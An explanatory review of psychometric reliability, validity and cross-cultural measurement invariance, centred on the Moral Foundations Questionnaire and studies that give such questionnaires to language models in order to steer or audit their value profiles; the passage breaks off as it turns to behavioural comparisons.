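# Can moral and risk dispositions be measured well enough to steer AI systems?

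## How a disposition is measured and how the measurement could steer an AI

A disposition is a lasting tendency to judge or choose in a certain way. For example, people differ in how much weight they give loyalty when they judge an act, and in how risky a gamble they will accept. Psychologists and economists measure dispositions with instruments such as questionnaires, sets of moral dilemmas and choices between lotteries. Each instrument has a fixed rule for turning answers into scores. A value profile is a set of scores on several dispositions, and it can describe a person, a country or an AI model.

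AI researchers and developers now apply these instruments to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer may tune a model towards a chosen profile by training, prompting or altering the model's internal activity. A researcher may audit a finished model by scoring it to see which dispositions it shows. Both practices assume that the scores are repeatable, that they reflect the dispositions they are named after, and that a given score means the same thing across countries. Psychologists have worked on these assumptions for more than a century, and many of their checks use simple algebra.

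### From answers to a score

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), which argues against testing AI models with instruments built for people, works through one item from the Big Five Inventory-2, a common personality questionnaire. The item completes the phrase "I am someone who" with "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The respondent picks one of five options, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The scorer converts the choice to a number from 1 to 5 and averages it with the scores for other items on the same disposition, here open-mindedness.

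Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. An open-minded person, for example, should disagree with "prefers to do things as they have always been done", so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, which turns a 2 into a 4. In lottery tasks, people make choices instead of rating their agreement, and the score may simply be the number of times they chose the safer option.

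A respondent who thought hard, one who guessed and one who misread half the page can all score 3.8, so telling them apart requires evidence other than the score.

### Random error and reliability

The usual starting point is classical test theory, which Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, sets out in one line:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is what a person would average over endless repetitions of the test. The error is whatever happens to differ on this occasion, such as a skipped word or a bad mood. Nobody can observe the two parts separately in one person, but their spread across many people can be estimated, and reliability is the ratio

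reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

where variance is the standard measure of spread. If true scores have a variance of 3 and errors a variance of 2, reliability is 3/5, or 0.6. The same number is the correlation to expect between two administrations of the test to the same people, so long as nobody's disposition changes in between. This is why researchers estimate reliability with a test-retest correlation. They can also compare two equivalent wordings of the test (parallel-forms reliability) or check whether the items within it agree with each other (internal consistency). Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common benchmark for established human instruments.

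Reliability is a ratio that depends on how much the people measured differ from each other, as well as on the instrument's noise. Krajcsi points out that university students are more alike than people their age in general, so the same questionnaire with the same amount of noise can have a lower reliability among them. In the example above, if the variance of true scores drops from 3 to 1 and the error variance stays the same, reliability falls from 0.6 to 0.33 even though the instrument is just as precise.

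For a single person the more useful figure is the standard error, the typical distance between observed and true score:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.6, the standard error of measurement is √0.4, or about 0.63 standard deviations. On a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, that is 6.3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone whose true score is 55 will score between about 43 and 67 on 95% of occasions. The same person could therefore score well below average on one day and far above it on another.

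Error also weakens every correlation that involves the score, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose two dispositions correlate at 0.5, and the instruments for them have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.49. The observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.81 × √0.49, or 0.32. As Lin notes, a measure therefore cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so the weaker instrument here could never show a correlation above 0.70. Low reliability also affects comparisons between groups, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues against some researchers who have written otherwise. Random error leaves the raw gap between two group averages unchanged but widens the spread within each group, so the gap shrinks when researchers express it in standard deviations,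 as they usually do.

The standard remedy is to measure more. Take a short task with true-score variance 1 and error variance 3, hence a reliability of 0.25. If people complete four parallel versions and the scorer averages them, the true part stays at 1 while the independent errors partly cancel and their variance falls to 3/4. Reliability becomes 1/1.75, or 0.57. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula:

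reliability of the average of n measures = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one measure. Returns diminish quickly. It would take twelve versions of this task to reach 0.8.

### Errors that repeat

Averaging several versions of a questionnaire does not remove an error that they all share. For example, many respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. If agreeing always raises the score, this habit may add 0.4 points to a person's score on each of four versions, and therefore 0.4 points to the average. Such a pattern is a measurement artifact, which means that it is produced by the wording, the order of the answers or the forced choice rather than by the disposition.

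Reliability coefficients detect almost no artifacts. An artifact that adds the same amount to everyone's score shifts the mean but not the variances, so reliability does not change. The effect is worse when some people habitually say yes and others do not, because this habit, called acquiescence, repeats from one occasion to the next and the formula counts it as true score. Suppose that in the twelve-version example, half of the repeatable variance of 1 comes from the disposition and half from acquiescence. Reliability still rises to 0.8, and would approach 1 with enough versions, but the score's correlation with the disposition would never exceed 0.71.

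Lin describes how a language model's score can also be stable without measuring the disposition. Well-known questionnaires appear in training data, so a model may give coherent and stable answers because it was trained on the wording, and the answers can lose that coherence when a researcher rephrases the questions. Lin compares such a score to the reading of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which is at its maximum every time someone checks.

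A test has to be designed to remove response artifacts, or at least to make them push scores in opposite directions. Reverse-keyed items do this for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, because agreeing raises the score on half the items and lowers it on the rest. Shuffling answer options or swapping their labels works in a similar way, although Lin adds that averaging over formats reduces bias only to the extent that the format effects are symmetrical. However, a respondent who answers "agree a little" to every item on a balanced questionnaire scores 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to exactly 3. Sühr and colleagues report this pattern in some language models, and observe that human averages on the Big Five are also near the midpoint, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A respondent can therefore get a "human-like" average while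 ignoring the content of the items.

### Whether the score measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the disposition it is named after. Sühr and colleagues favour a strict definition, on which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Lin cites the same requirement but puts more weight on another part of the tradition, which holds that validity applies to an interpretation of scores from certain test-takers and that evidence for it accumulates. On either view, a questionnaire that works for adults may not be valid for a language model, even if the model can fill it in.

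Much of the evidence is correlational. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, describe convergent validity as the degree to which different measures capture a common characteristic. If a questionnaire and a lottery task both measure willingness to take risks, people who score high on one should score high on the other. If they don't, "willingness to take risks" may refer to several separate traits, such as one for money and others for health and sport.

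Two instruments can agree because they share a flaw, so agreement alone doesn't show that either measures what it is meant to. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary test of machine intelligence whose inventors validate it against older tests presented as measuring the same thing. If the older tests measured something else, agreement with them would count against the new one. An instrument therefore also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it correlates weakly or not at all with measures of different things. Suppose researchers measure loyalty and caution, each by questionnaire and by a choice task. The two loyalty measures correlate at 0.30, but the loyalty questionnaire correlates at 0.60 with the caution questionnaire. Unless loyal people really are that much more cautious, the questionnaire scores reflect people's habits in answering questionnaires more than their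 loyalty.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behaviour outside the test. It is arguably the most important evidence for steering an AI, because what matters is how the model behaves in use. Some studies of models examine a closely related property called ecological validity. Lin reports cases in which scores did not match behaviour, such as a model that scored low on extraversion but wrote highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios. A weak correlation with behaviour does not necessarily mean that the questionnaire is poor. A single observed decision is a very unreliable measure, and by the attenuation formula it would lower the correlation even if the questionnaire were excellent. A fair test of prediction therefore requires observing behaviour many times.

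### Comparing one group with another

Comparisons between countries, or between people and models, need one more property. Psychologists model the answer to a single item as

item = intercept + loading × disposition + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the disposition rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose disposition is at zero, where zero is usually the average of a reference group. In the human data that Sühr and colleagues use, the "inventive" item has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the disposition accounts for 0.60², or 36 per cent, of the variance in answers. They then gave the questionnaire to an early version of GPT-4 a hundred times and treated the runs as if they were a hundred people, which is a debatable choice. The loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variance. The item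 therefore largely failed to measure open-mindedness in the model, if the model has that disposition at all.

Measurement invariance means that people with the same disposition get the same expected score whatever group they belong to. Researchers test for it in steps, and *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* (Menold, Biddle and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps and the comparisons each one permits.

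- Configural invariance means that the same items group together under the same dispositions in every country. It permits no comparison of scores.
- Metric invariance adds equal loadings. One unit of the disposition then moves the answers equally far everywhere, and researchers can compare correlations between countries.
- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and only at this point can they compare averages.

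A difference in intercepts can look like a difference in disposition. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.5 in two countries, and the average disposition in both is zero. The intercept is 3.0 in country A and 3.4 in country B, perhaps because the translation in B sounds milder or because agreeing is considered polite there. The average responses will then also be 3.0 and 3.4. An analyst who assumes the item works identically in both countries will divide the gap of 0.4 by the loading and report that people in B are 0.8 units higher on the disposition, when there is no difference. The error can't be detected from B's data alone, because correlations within each country look normal, and a larger sample only makes the false gap look more certain. The size of the error depends on how many items have shifted intercepts. The average over ten items moves by only 0.04 if one of them has this shift,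 but by the full 0.4 if all ten do.

Habits of answering can break invariance at different steps. According to Menold and colleagues, a tendency to choose the extreme ends of the scale makes loadings unequal, whereas acquiescence, which adds a constant, makes intercepts unequal. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) reports that careless answers are not purely random error either. The researchers gave 1,112 Turkish university students a questionnaire on attitudes to sustainable development that contained a hidden instruction to choose "neutral", which 126 students failed to follow. Loadings were the same for attentive and careless students but intercepts differed, which the researchers link to acquiescence. Average scores can therefore differ between two countries just because respondents in one are more careless.

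Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, write that the strict forms of scalar invariance rarely hold and that researchers often ignore the problem and compare the averages anyway. *Clusters of cultures* raises the same worry about the well-known maps of national values, which are based on country averages of individual survey answers.

A failure of invariance can sometimes be partly repaired. Menold and colleagues surveyed refugees in Germany about their experience of health care, 183 in English and 121 in Arabic, and at first had to reject invariance at every step. Respondents had also rated short stories about fictional patients. Everyone rated the same stories, so differences in the ratings showed how each person used words like "good" and "bad". After rescaling the answers to account for this, the researchers could no longer reject configural or metric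 invariance, or, in one version of the analysis, scalar invariance. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and education brought no such improvement. The method makes the survey longer, with up to five stories for every item. Van De Schoot and colleagues discuss approximate invariance, which doesn't require a longer survey. The statistical model allows many small differences in intercepts and loadings instead of forcing them all to zero. This suits scales with slight flaws everywhere and would not solve the problem in country B.

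### What each use demands

How good an instrument has to be depends on what the scores are for. Copying a population, matching a user and auditing a model have different requirements.

A developer who wants a model to reflect the average profile of a population can tolerate considerable random error. Across 1,000 respondents the errors nearly cancel, and the average is accurate to about 0.03 standard deviations even when each individual score is poor. A larger sample does not remove artifacts such as a shifted intercept. The developer also has to score the model to know whether it has reached the target, and if the items have different intercepts or loadings for models than for people, the same score will represent a different disposition. Averages also discard the spread. If half the people in a country answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is 3, a position nobody holds. Lin asks those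 who simulate populations to reproduce the whole distribution of human answers and to show that the match holds when questions are reworded without changing their meaning.

Matching an AI to one user reverses the priorities, because errors can't average out across people and the standard error of 0.63 applies in full. If a client scores one standard deviation above average in risk tolerance on a test with a reliability of 0.6, the best estimate of the client's true position is only 0.6 standard deviations above average, because high scores partly reflect chance. An agent tuned to the raw score would on average take more risk than the client wants. Testing the client on four separate occasions, if the client is willing, would raise the reliability to 0.86 and cut the standard error to 0.38. The score must also stay stable from month to month and predict choices in the field where the agent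 will act, since a person's boldness on a ski slope may be a poor guide to how much risk they want in a pension. Invariance matters less if the developer compares the user only with similar people. *Measurement invariance of the PROMIS emotional distress and subjective well-being domains*, a study of autistic and other adolescents, reports that comparing average scores between groups needs scalar invariance, while metric invariance may suffice for work within one group. A service that sets a single threshold for clients in twenty countries still needs equal intercepts across them.

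Even if all of these problems were solved, an exact profile of a population or a client would still only be a description. A perfect questionnaire might establish that a nation gives almost no weight to the interests of foreigners, or that a client enjoys gambling with money the family needs for rent. Whether an AI system should share the first attitude or act on the second is a moral and political question that reliable measurement can't settle. Someone who wants to copy a profile needs a separate argument, for instance that people are entitled to have agents act on their own preferences, or that a public system should answer to the public's values, and such arguments also have limits.

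Auditing requires no copying, but it depends most heavily on validity, because the test-taker is no longer a person. Repeating the same prompt is a weak check. When temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, is zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the test-retest correlation looks excellent. Lin warns that this may also be the condition least like ordinary use. A better check is to reword the items, relabel the options and see whether the profile stays the same. This has to be repeated for each new version of the model, since evidence of reliability doesn't carry over after an update. Sühr and colleagues conclude that auditors should stop using human tests and build instruments for AI from the start. Some results that Lin reviews suggest this is feasible. A measure of positive and negative associations designed for language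 models correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text the models went on to write, although sentiment is simpler than morality or risk.

An audit is also less informative when it reuses the test the model was tuned on. A model that has learned to give the desired answers to thirty items will pass a test of those items even if its behavior elsewhere hasn't changed. To check whether its behavior has changed more broadly, the auditor needs questions and tasks that weren't used in the tuning.

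## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire across countries and over time

Psychologists have used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in hundreds of studies, and researchers have more recently given it to language models. It gives a value profile, with a score for each of several moral concerns. The questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. On this theory, people judge right and wrong quickly and by intuition, and find their reasons afterwards. The intuitions come from a small number of innate "foundations", on which each culture builds its own rules. Indian Brahmins, for example, think it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Westerners see nothing wrong with either act, but according to the theory, the rule comes from a concern with purity that people anywhere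 can have.

The five original foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), a concern must meet five criteria to qualify as a foundation. It must be common when people judge others' conduct, trigger automatic feelings, occur widely across cultures, show signs of being innate and fit an existing evolutionary explanation. Researchers often group care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together.

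### The 30-item questionnaire and its revision

Jesse Graham and colleagues published the 30-item version in 2011. In the relevance half, respondents rate how much a consideration matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the judgement half, they rate their agreement with moral statements, also from 0 to 5. *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society* (Akhtar, Francis and colleagues, 2023) prints the full wording.

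| Foundation | Relevance item | Judgement item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Whether or not someone was cruel | It can never be right to kill a human being |
| Fairness | Whether or not someone acted unfairly | Justice is the most important requirement for a society |
| Loyalty | Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty | I am proud of my country's history |
| Authority | Whether or not an action caused chaos or disorder | Respect for authority is something all children need to learn |
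| Purity | Whether or not someone did something disgusting | Chastity is an important and valuable virtue |

Each foundation has three items in each format, and the scorer averages the six answers. Two extra items detect people who aren't paying attention. One is whether someone was good at maths, which hardly anyone who reads it will rate as highly relevant to right and wrong. A 20-item short form keeps four items per foundation, two in each format.

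Critics objected that "fairness" covered two ideas, that everyone should get the same and that those who work harder should get more. Atari and colleagues therefore split it into equality and proportionality in their revision, the MFQ-2, which has six items for each of six foundations. An equality item reads "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and a proportionality item reads "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money". They narrowed 116 candidate items using responses from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then made the final selection with data from 19 further nations. They also dropped the relevance format, so respondents now rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 to 5.

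Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality has good support. Across the 19 nations, the two correlated at only 0.21 on average, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. If they were opposite ends of one scale, the correlations would be strongly negative. The split also means that old and new profiles can't be converted into each other, because the 2011 fairness score only weakly predicts either new score. In a mostly American sample, Atari and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality.

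In the same sample, the MFQ-2 was somewhat more valid than the older version, explaining on average 37 per cent of the variance in 30 other scores, against 30 per cent. Those scores also came from self-report measures, such as scales of empathy, authoritarianism and religiosity. The result is therefore evidence that the MFQ-2 agrees with related questionnaires, but much weaker evidence that it predicts what people do.

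### How repeatable the scores are

Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, rises with the number of items and with the correlations among them. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a plan for a study of charitable donations, gives the alphas originally reported for the 30-item version as 0.69 for care, 0.65 for fairness, 0.71 for loyalty, 0.74 for authority and 0.84 for purity. Two of the five fall below the customary threshold of 0.70. *Risk perception and behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic* attributes this partly to the designers' choice of items that covered the breadth of each foundation, which reduced consistency. Lower consistency matters more when measuring individuals than groups. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, one person's fairness score has a standard error of √0.35, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

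The MFQ-2 is more reliable. Atari and colleagues prefer omega, a coefficient related to alpha that doesn't assume all items reflect the foundation equally well. Averaged over the 19 nations, omega ranged from 0.82 for purity to 0.90 for care. Alpha gives slightly less favourable results, as low as 0.65 for purity in Japan and Saudi Arabia.

Neither coefficient shows whether a person's scores stay stable over time. Graham and colleagues gave a group of students the 2011 questionnaire twice, about five weeks apart, and found test-retest correlations of about 0.7 for four foundations and 0.8 for purity. The studies behind the MFQ-2 surveyed each sample only once, so they provide no test-retest correlations.

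In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017) reasoned that if innate moral foundations underlie political views, people's foundation scores should be stable over the years, changes in them should precede changes in political attitudes, and they should be partly heritable. They found substantial change in individuals' scores, little sign that these changes accounted for changes in attitudes, and little evidence of heritability. In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tested whether ideology instead predicts foundation scores, and found consistent evidence that it does in two panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, and a nationally representative survey. On this account, a person first becomes a conservative and then comes to rate loyalty and authority as morally important.

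Measurement error could produce some of both results. With a reliability of 0.7, scores from two occasions will correlate at only 0.7 even if nobody changes. Error can also make one variable seem to follow the other. Suppose a foundation and an ideology are both perfectly stable and correlate at 0.5, and researchers measure the foundation with a reliability of 0.5 and the ideology with 0.9. If they predict each second score from both first scores, ideology gets a weight of 0.19 in predicting the later foundation score, while the foundation gets 0.04 in predicting later ideology. Ideology seems to lead even though neither has changed, because the first foundation score is a noisy measure of the true foundation and ideology supplies some of the missing information. Studies of this kind therefore need to correct for measurement error before they can establish which comes first. They still give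 reason not to treat a single MFQ score as a fixed fact about a person, since a score is no safer to copy if it shifts because of noise rather than politics.

### Twenty-seven countries against thirty

Before comparing countries, researchers have to show that the items group under the same foundations in each one. They usually test this with confirmatory factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved variable that explains why certain answers rise and fall together. The analyst specifies which items belong to which factor, and software checks how well this model reproduces the correlations in the data. Two statistics of fit recur in the debate. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all items are unrelated. A perfect model scores 1, and analysts generally call 0.95 good and 0.90 acceptable. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA)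 measures misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity, so lower is better. Values below 0.06 are good, and values below 0.08 are acceptable.

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier applied this method to university students' answers to the 20-item form in 27 countries. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model in one set and test the revision in another. In all nine countries of the first set, the original five-factor model produced an estimated correlation above 1, which is impossible, between at least two factors. This usually means the model has more separate factors than the answers support. When the researchers pooled these countries and rotated the factors as close as possible to the theory's five, only 10 of the 20 items were most strongly related to their intended factor.

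The repaired model ran in six of the nine countries in the second set, but in only two of nine in the third. In those six, CFI was 0.870 with the same grouping of items, 0.819 with equal loadings and 0.621 with equal intercepts, while RMSEA rose from 0.065 to 0.100. Comparisons of averages depend on equal intercepts, and the model fit very poorly at that step. Iurino and Saucier concluded that they could not support the claim that the five foundations generalise.

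Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) also used the short form, in 30 societies, but reached the opposite main conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*. They reported that the five factors were stable across WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD cultures, though item loadings differed between the two groups.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Iurino and Saucier required the model to fit each country separately, with samples of between 139 and 411 people, while Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocs. Pooling countries provides far more data, which makes impossible estimates less likely, but it also averages over countries that may differ. The non-WEIRD bloc could fit the model as a whole even if Peru and Japan departed from it in opposite ways. Atari and colleagues also call the two-way division problematic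 because societies differ from the West by degrees.

The teams also asked different questions. Iurino and Saucier asked whether the questionnaire justifies comparisons between countries. Doğruyol and colleagues mainly asked whether there are at least five moralities, which requires only that items group in the same way (configural invariance). Because the loadings in their data are unequal, the data lack metric invariance, and therefore the scalar invariance needed to compare averages. The two papers thus agree that the results don't justify comparing average scores between countries.

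Iurino and Saucier acknowledged that some features of their survey may have hurt the questionnaire's performance. All respondents saw the items in the same order, which can inflate correlations between neighbouring items, and the short form had too few items to model the two formats separately. But other questionnaires given to the same students worked better across countries. A survey of general beliefs about how the world works, developed from the start by an international team, produced impossible estimates in only two countries.

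### Three studies in single countries

Cultural distance from the West can't fully explain the questionnaire's problems, because they also appear in Belgium, a WEIRD country. De Buck and Pauwels gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students in Ghent (*Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, 2023). The alphas ranged from 0.41 to 0.53. Having fewer items explains only part of this, since by the Spearman-Brown formula, cutting each scale from six items to four should have lowered the original alphas to between about 0.55 and 0.78. The five-factor model produced no solution, and the best alternative, with three factors, had a CFI of only 0.72.

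The same students completed a second instrument built on the same theory, the Sacredness Scale, in which respondents say how much money they would want for committing violations such as kicking a dog hard in the head. The five-factor model fitted these answers much better, with a CFI of 0.94. Yet corresponding scores on the two instruments correlated only moderately, even after the statistical model had removed random error: 0.40 for care and fairness combined, 0.32 for loyalty and authority combined, and 0.50 for purity. Loyalty and authority on one instrument also correlated with purity on the other at 0.31 and 0.34, about as strongly as with their own counterpart. Convergent validity was therefore weak, and loyalty and authority had almost no discriminant validity. A developer who wanted to copy these students' regard for loyalty would get a different target from each instrument. De Buck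 and Pauwels advise against using the short form and recommend testing the MFQ-2 instead.

In Pakistan, Akhtar and colleagues gave the full 30 items to 370 people aged 18 to 26 who had always lived in Punjab. Alphas ranged from 0.55 for loyalty to 0.70 for care. The answers formed two main groups based on question format, one containing only relevance items and the other only judgement items. Each group included items from all five foundations. For example, people's ratings of how relevant cruelty is correlated more strongly with their ratings of how relevant disloyalty is than with their agreement that killing is never right.

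The team turned the two groups into 12-item scales with alphas of 0.89 and 0.88, but the scales correlated at only 0.29. They recommend the relevance scale for Muslim societies because it was unrelated to religiosity, whereas the judgement scale correlated with religiosity at 0.23. However, the 12 relevance items, which cover cruelty, betrayal, disgust and disorder, may be so consistent because each respondent has a habitual way of rating relevance. The high alpha would then be a measurement artifact, and adding more relevance items would only measure that habit more reliably.

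The MFQ-2 has a single format, so it avoids this split. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, by Wild, Fobi and Möhring, analysed MFQ-2 answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana, who completed the English version on paper in 2022. The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.980 and an RMSEA of 0.043, both good by the usual standards. A model with one general moral factor also met the CFI standard, at 0.956, and narrowly missed the RMSEA standard, at 0.062. The six-factor model fits better, but meeting the CFI standard would not have been enough to distinguish it from the one-factor model.

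Two other results from Ghana limit what can be inferred from a profile there. The purity scale had low internal consistency, with an alpha of 0.58. The individualizing and binding groups of foundations, which are meant to capture contrasting values, correlated at 0.97 after correction for measurement error, so the questionnaire barely distinguished them. Atari and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their own data, where the foundations formed a single cluster in 16 of 19 nations. The contrast between individualizing and binding values, familiar from research on American liberals and conservatives, may hold in only a few countries.

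### The reply from nineteen nations

Atari and colleagues accept much of the criticism of the older questionnaire and developed the MFQ-2 in response. They tested it on 3,902 people, about 205 in each nation, in samples that professional survey panels balanced by age, gender and political orientation. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes their caveat that respondents were "educated enough to complete the surveys online".

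With the same six factors in every nation, CFI was 0.896 and RMSEA 0.052. The researchers call this a good fit and strong evidence of configural invariance, which is generous, because their own supplement defines an acceptable CFI as above 0.90. The fit is still clearly better than that of the short form, which could not be fitted in most countries without changes. When each nation was fitted separately, only the United Arab Emirates and New Zealand reached 0.90, and Argentina was lowest at 0.79. After the researchers allowed 21 pairs of similar items to correlate for reasons other than their shared foundation, eight of the 19 nations reached 0.90. Part of the contrast with Iurino and Saucier, who had a CFI of 0.870 at the same step, comes from how strictly each team interpreted its figures.

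Atari and colleagues compared loadings and intercepts using a method called alignment, which does not require them to be exactly equal across countries. Exact equality almost always fails with so many countries. Alignment lets every loading and intercept vary by country, then searches for the national averages that leave most of these values nearly equal and only a few far apart. By a common rule of thumb, it is tolerable for up to 25 per cent of the values to still differ.

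Nearly all loadings passed, but the intercepts were less uniform. The table shows this, along with the average scores of the two nations with the widest gap in loyalty.

| Foundation | Intercepts that differ | Japan | Egypt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 3.03 | 4.38 | 1.35 |
| Equality | 21.9% | 2.27 | 3.56 | 1.29 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | 3.14 | 4.37 | 1.23 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | 2.66 | 4.42 | 1.76 |
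| Authority | 16.7% | 2.67 | 4.18 | 1.51 |
| Purity | 39.5% | 2.63 | 4.19 | 1.56 |

The MFQ-2 thus reached approximate scalar invariance for five foundations but not for purity. Loyalty only just passed, since 28 of its 114 intercepts (six items in 19 nations) differed and one more would have put it over the limit. The researchers conclude that scores on the five foundations can be compared reliably across cultures, and urge caution with purity. The purity item about treating the human body like a temple varied most between countries and was more closely tied to the authority factor than to purity.

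### What a gap between two countries can mean

Approximate scalar invariance rules out a few badly translated or oddly understood items as the cause of a national difference, but not a response habit that affects all items alike. If people in one country give higher answers to every loyalty item out of politeness, the alignment method will attribute the whole shift to loyalty and the results will show no problem, because the method selects the solution with the fewest deviating intercepts.

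The questionnaire offers little protection against this because none of the 36 items is reverse-keyed, which means that agreement always raises the score. The national averages also suggest a general tendency to score high or low across foundations. Japan has the lowest score on five of the six foundations and Egypt the highest on five. Egyptians scored higher than Japanese respondents on all six, by 1.45 points on average. If that average difference came from response habits, subtracting it would shrink the gap in loyalty from 1.76 to 0.31, and Egypt would put *less* relative weight on proportionality than Japan. But the scores are also consistent with Egyptians holding stronger moral convictions of every kind, in which case the subtraction would erase a true difference.

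Small differences between countries may be due to sampling error. Ireland averaged 3.29 on loyalty and New Zealand 3.22. With 205 people in each sample, the standard error of that difference is about 0.10, so the order of the two countries could easily reverse in a new survey.

Methodologists disagree about how much these problems should stop researchers from comparing countries. Wild and colleagues describe one camp that considers scalar invariance essential for comparing averages, and another that thinks the weaker levels often suffice and that strict rules lead researchers to discard meaningful findings. The lenient position is easiest to defend for relationships within countries, such as whether religious people score higher on purity in both Kenya and France. A developer who wants to give a model the average loyalty of Egypt or Japan needs the averages themselves, so the source of the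 common 1.45 points matters a great deal. Having Japanese and Egyptian respondents rate the same fictional cases, as Menold and colleagues did with refugees, could help identify that source.

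## Moral questionnaires given to language models

In *AI Psychometrics* (2024), an early study that gave the MFQ to language models, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues compared several models' scores with those of politically moderate Americans. The models scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity, which in people usually goes with conservative views. Finding out whether such a profile describes anything about a model requires the checks that psychologists run on people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues ran several of these checks on models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025).

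They tested 17 models, from Google's small Gemma 3 1B to its much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides the 30-item MFQ, the models answered the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale. The sexism test covers hostile sexism ("Women are too easily offended") and benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. The racism test includes the claim that Black Americans would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. The researchers asked each question separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They ran every test five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of a model's word choice.

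### Rewording, reversing and repunctuating

Jung and colleagues altered the questions in three ways: they rephrased every item, reversed the order of the answer options, and changed the end of the prompt from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the 17 models.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items rephrased | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
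| Answer options reversed | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Colon changed to question mark | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The researchers call consistency acceptable for rephrased items and low for reversed options, although the averages are similar, because they held the two to different standards. For rephrased items they compared models with people, who also change some answers when an item is reworded. They recruited 150 Americans to answer both versions and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. They counted a model as an outlier only if its consistency fell below almost the whole human range, which is a lenient test. Most models passed, and the failures were all on the racism scale. For reversed options the researchers expected consistency close to 1, because reversing the options doesn't change their meaning and earlier research had found little effect on people.

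Gemma 3 1B is an extreme case. On the racism test, reversing the options changed its answers every time, while changing the punctuation never did. A respondent who always picked the first option on the list would produce the same result. Other kinds of moral test have the same weakness. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers to dilemmas can change when "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)".

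The two Gemini models kept only 71 and 67 per cent of their MFQ answers when a colon in the prompt became a question mark, which was worse than nearly all the smaller models. Some of this is probably chance variation that would also appear if the prompt stayed the same. None of the three checks isolates that variation, so the figures can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from changing the prompt.

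### Tests that agree with each other

To test convergent validity, Jung and colleagues predicted three correlations from theory and studies of people, and all three had the expected sign. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (0.47), those that gave more weight to authority scored higher on benevolent sexism (0.43), and those that gave more weight to fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37).

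This is weak evidence that the expected relationships exist in models, although the researchers take it as confirmation. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and none of the three does. The models are also not independent, since five belong to the Qwen family and four to the Gemma family.

Socially desirable answering would also produce some of this pattern. Developers train models to disavow prejudice, some more thoroughly than others. A thoroughly trained model would score low on sexism and racism and probably high on fairness. This would explain two of the three correlations even if the answers were unrelated to how the model treats women or Black people. Comparing the answers with the model's behaviour is therefore more informative.

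### Letters, housing and advice

Jung and colleagues compared each test with a task that resembles ordinary use. These comparisons cover 16 models. They leave out Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, because it did not follow the instructions well enough.

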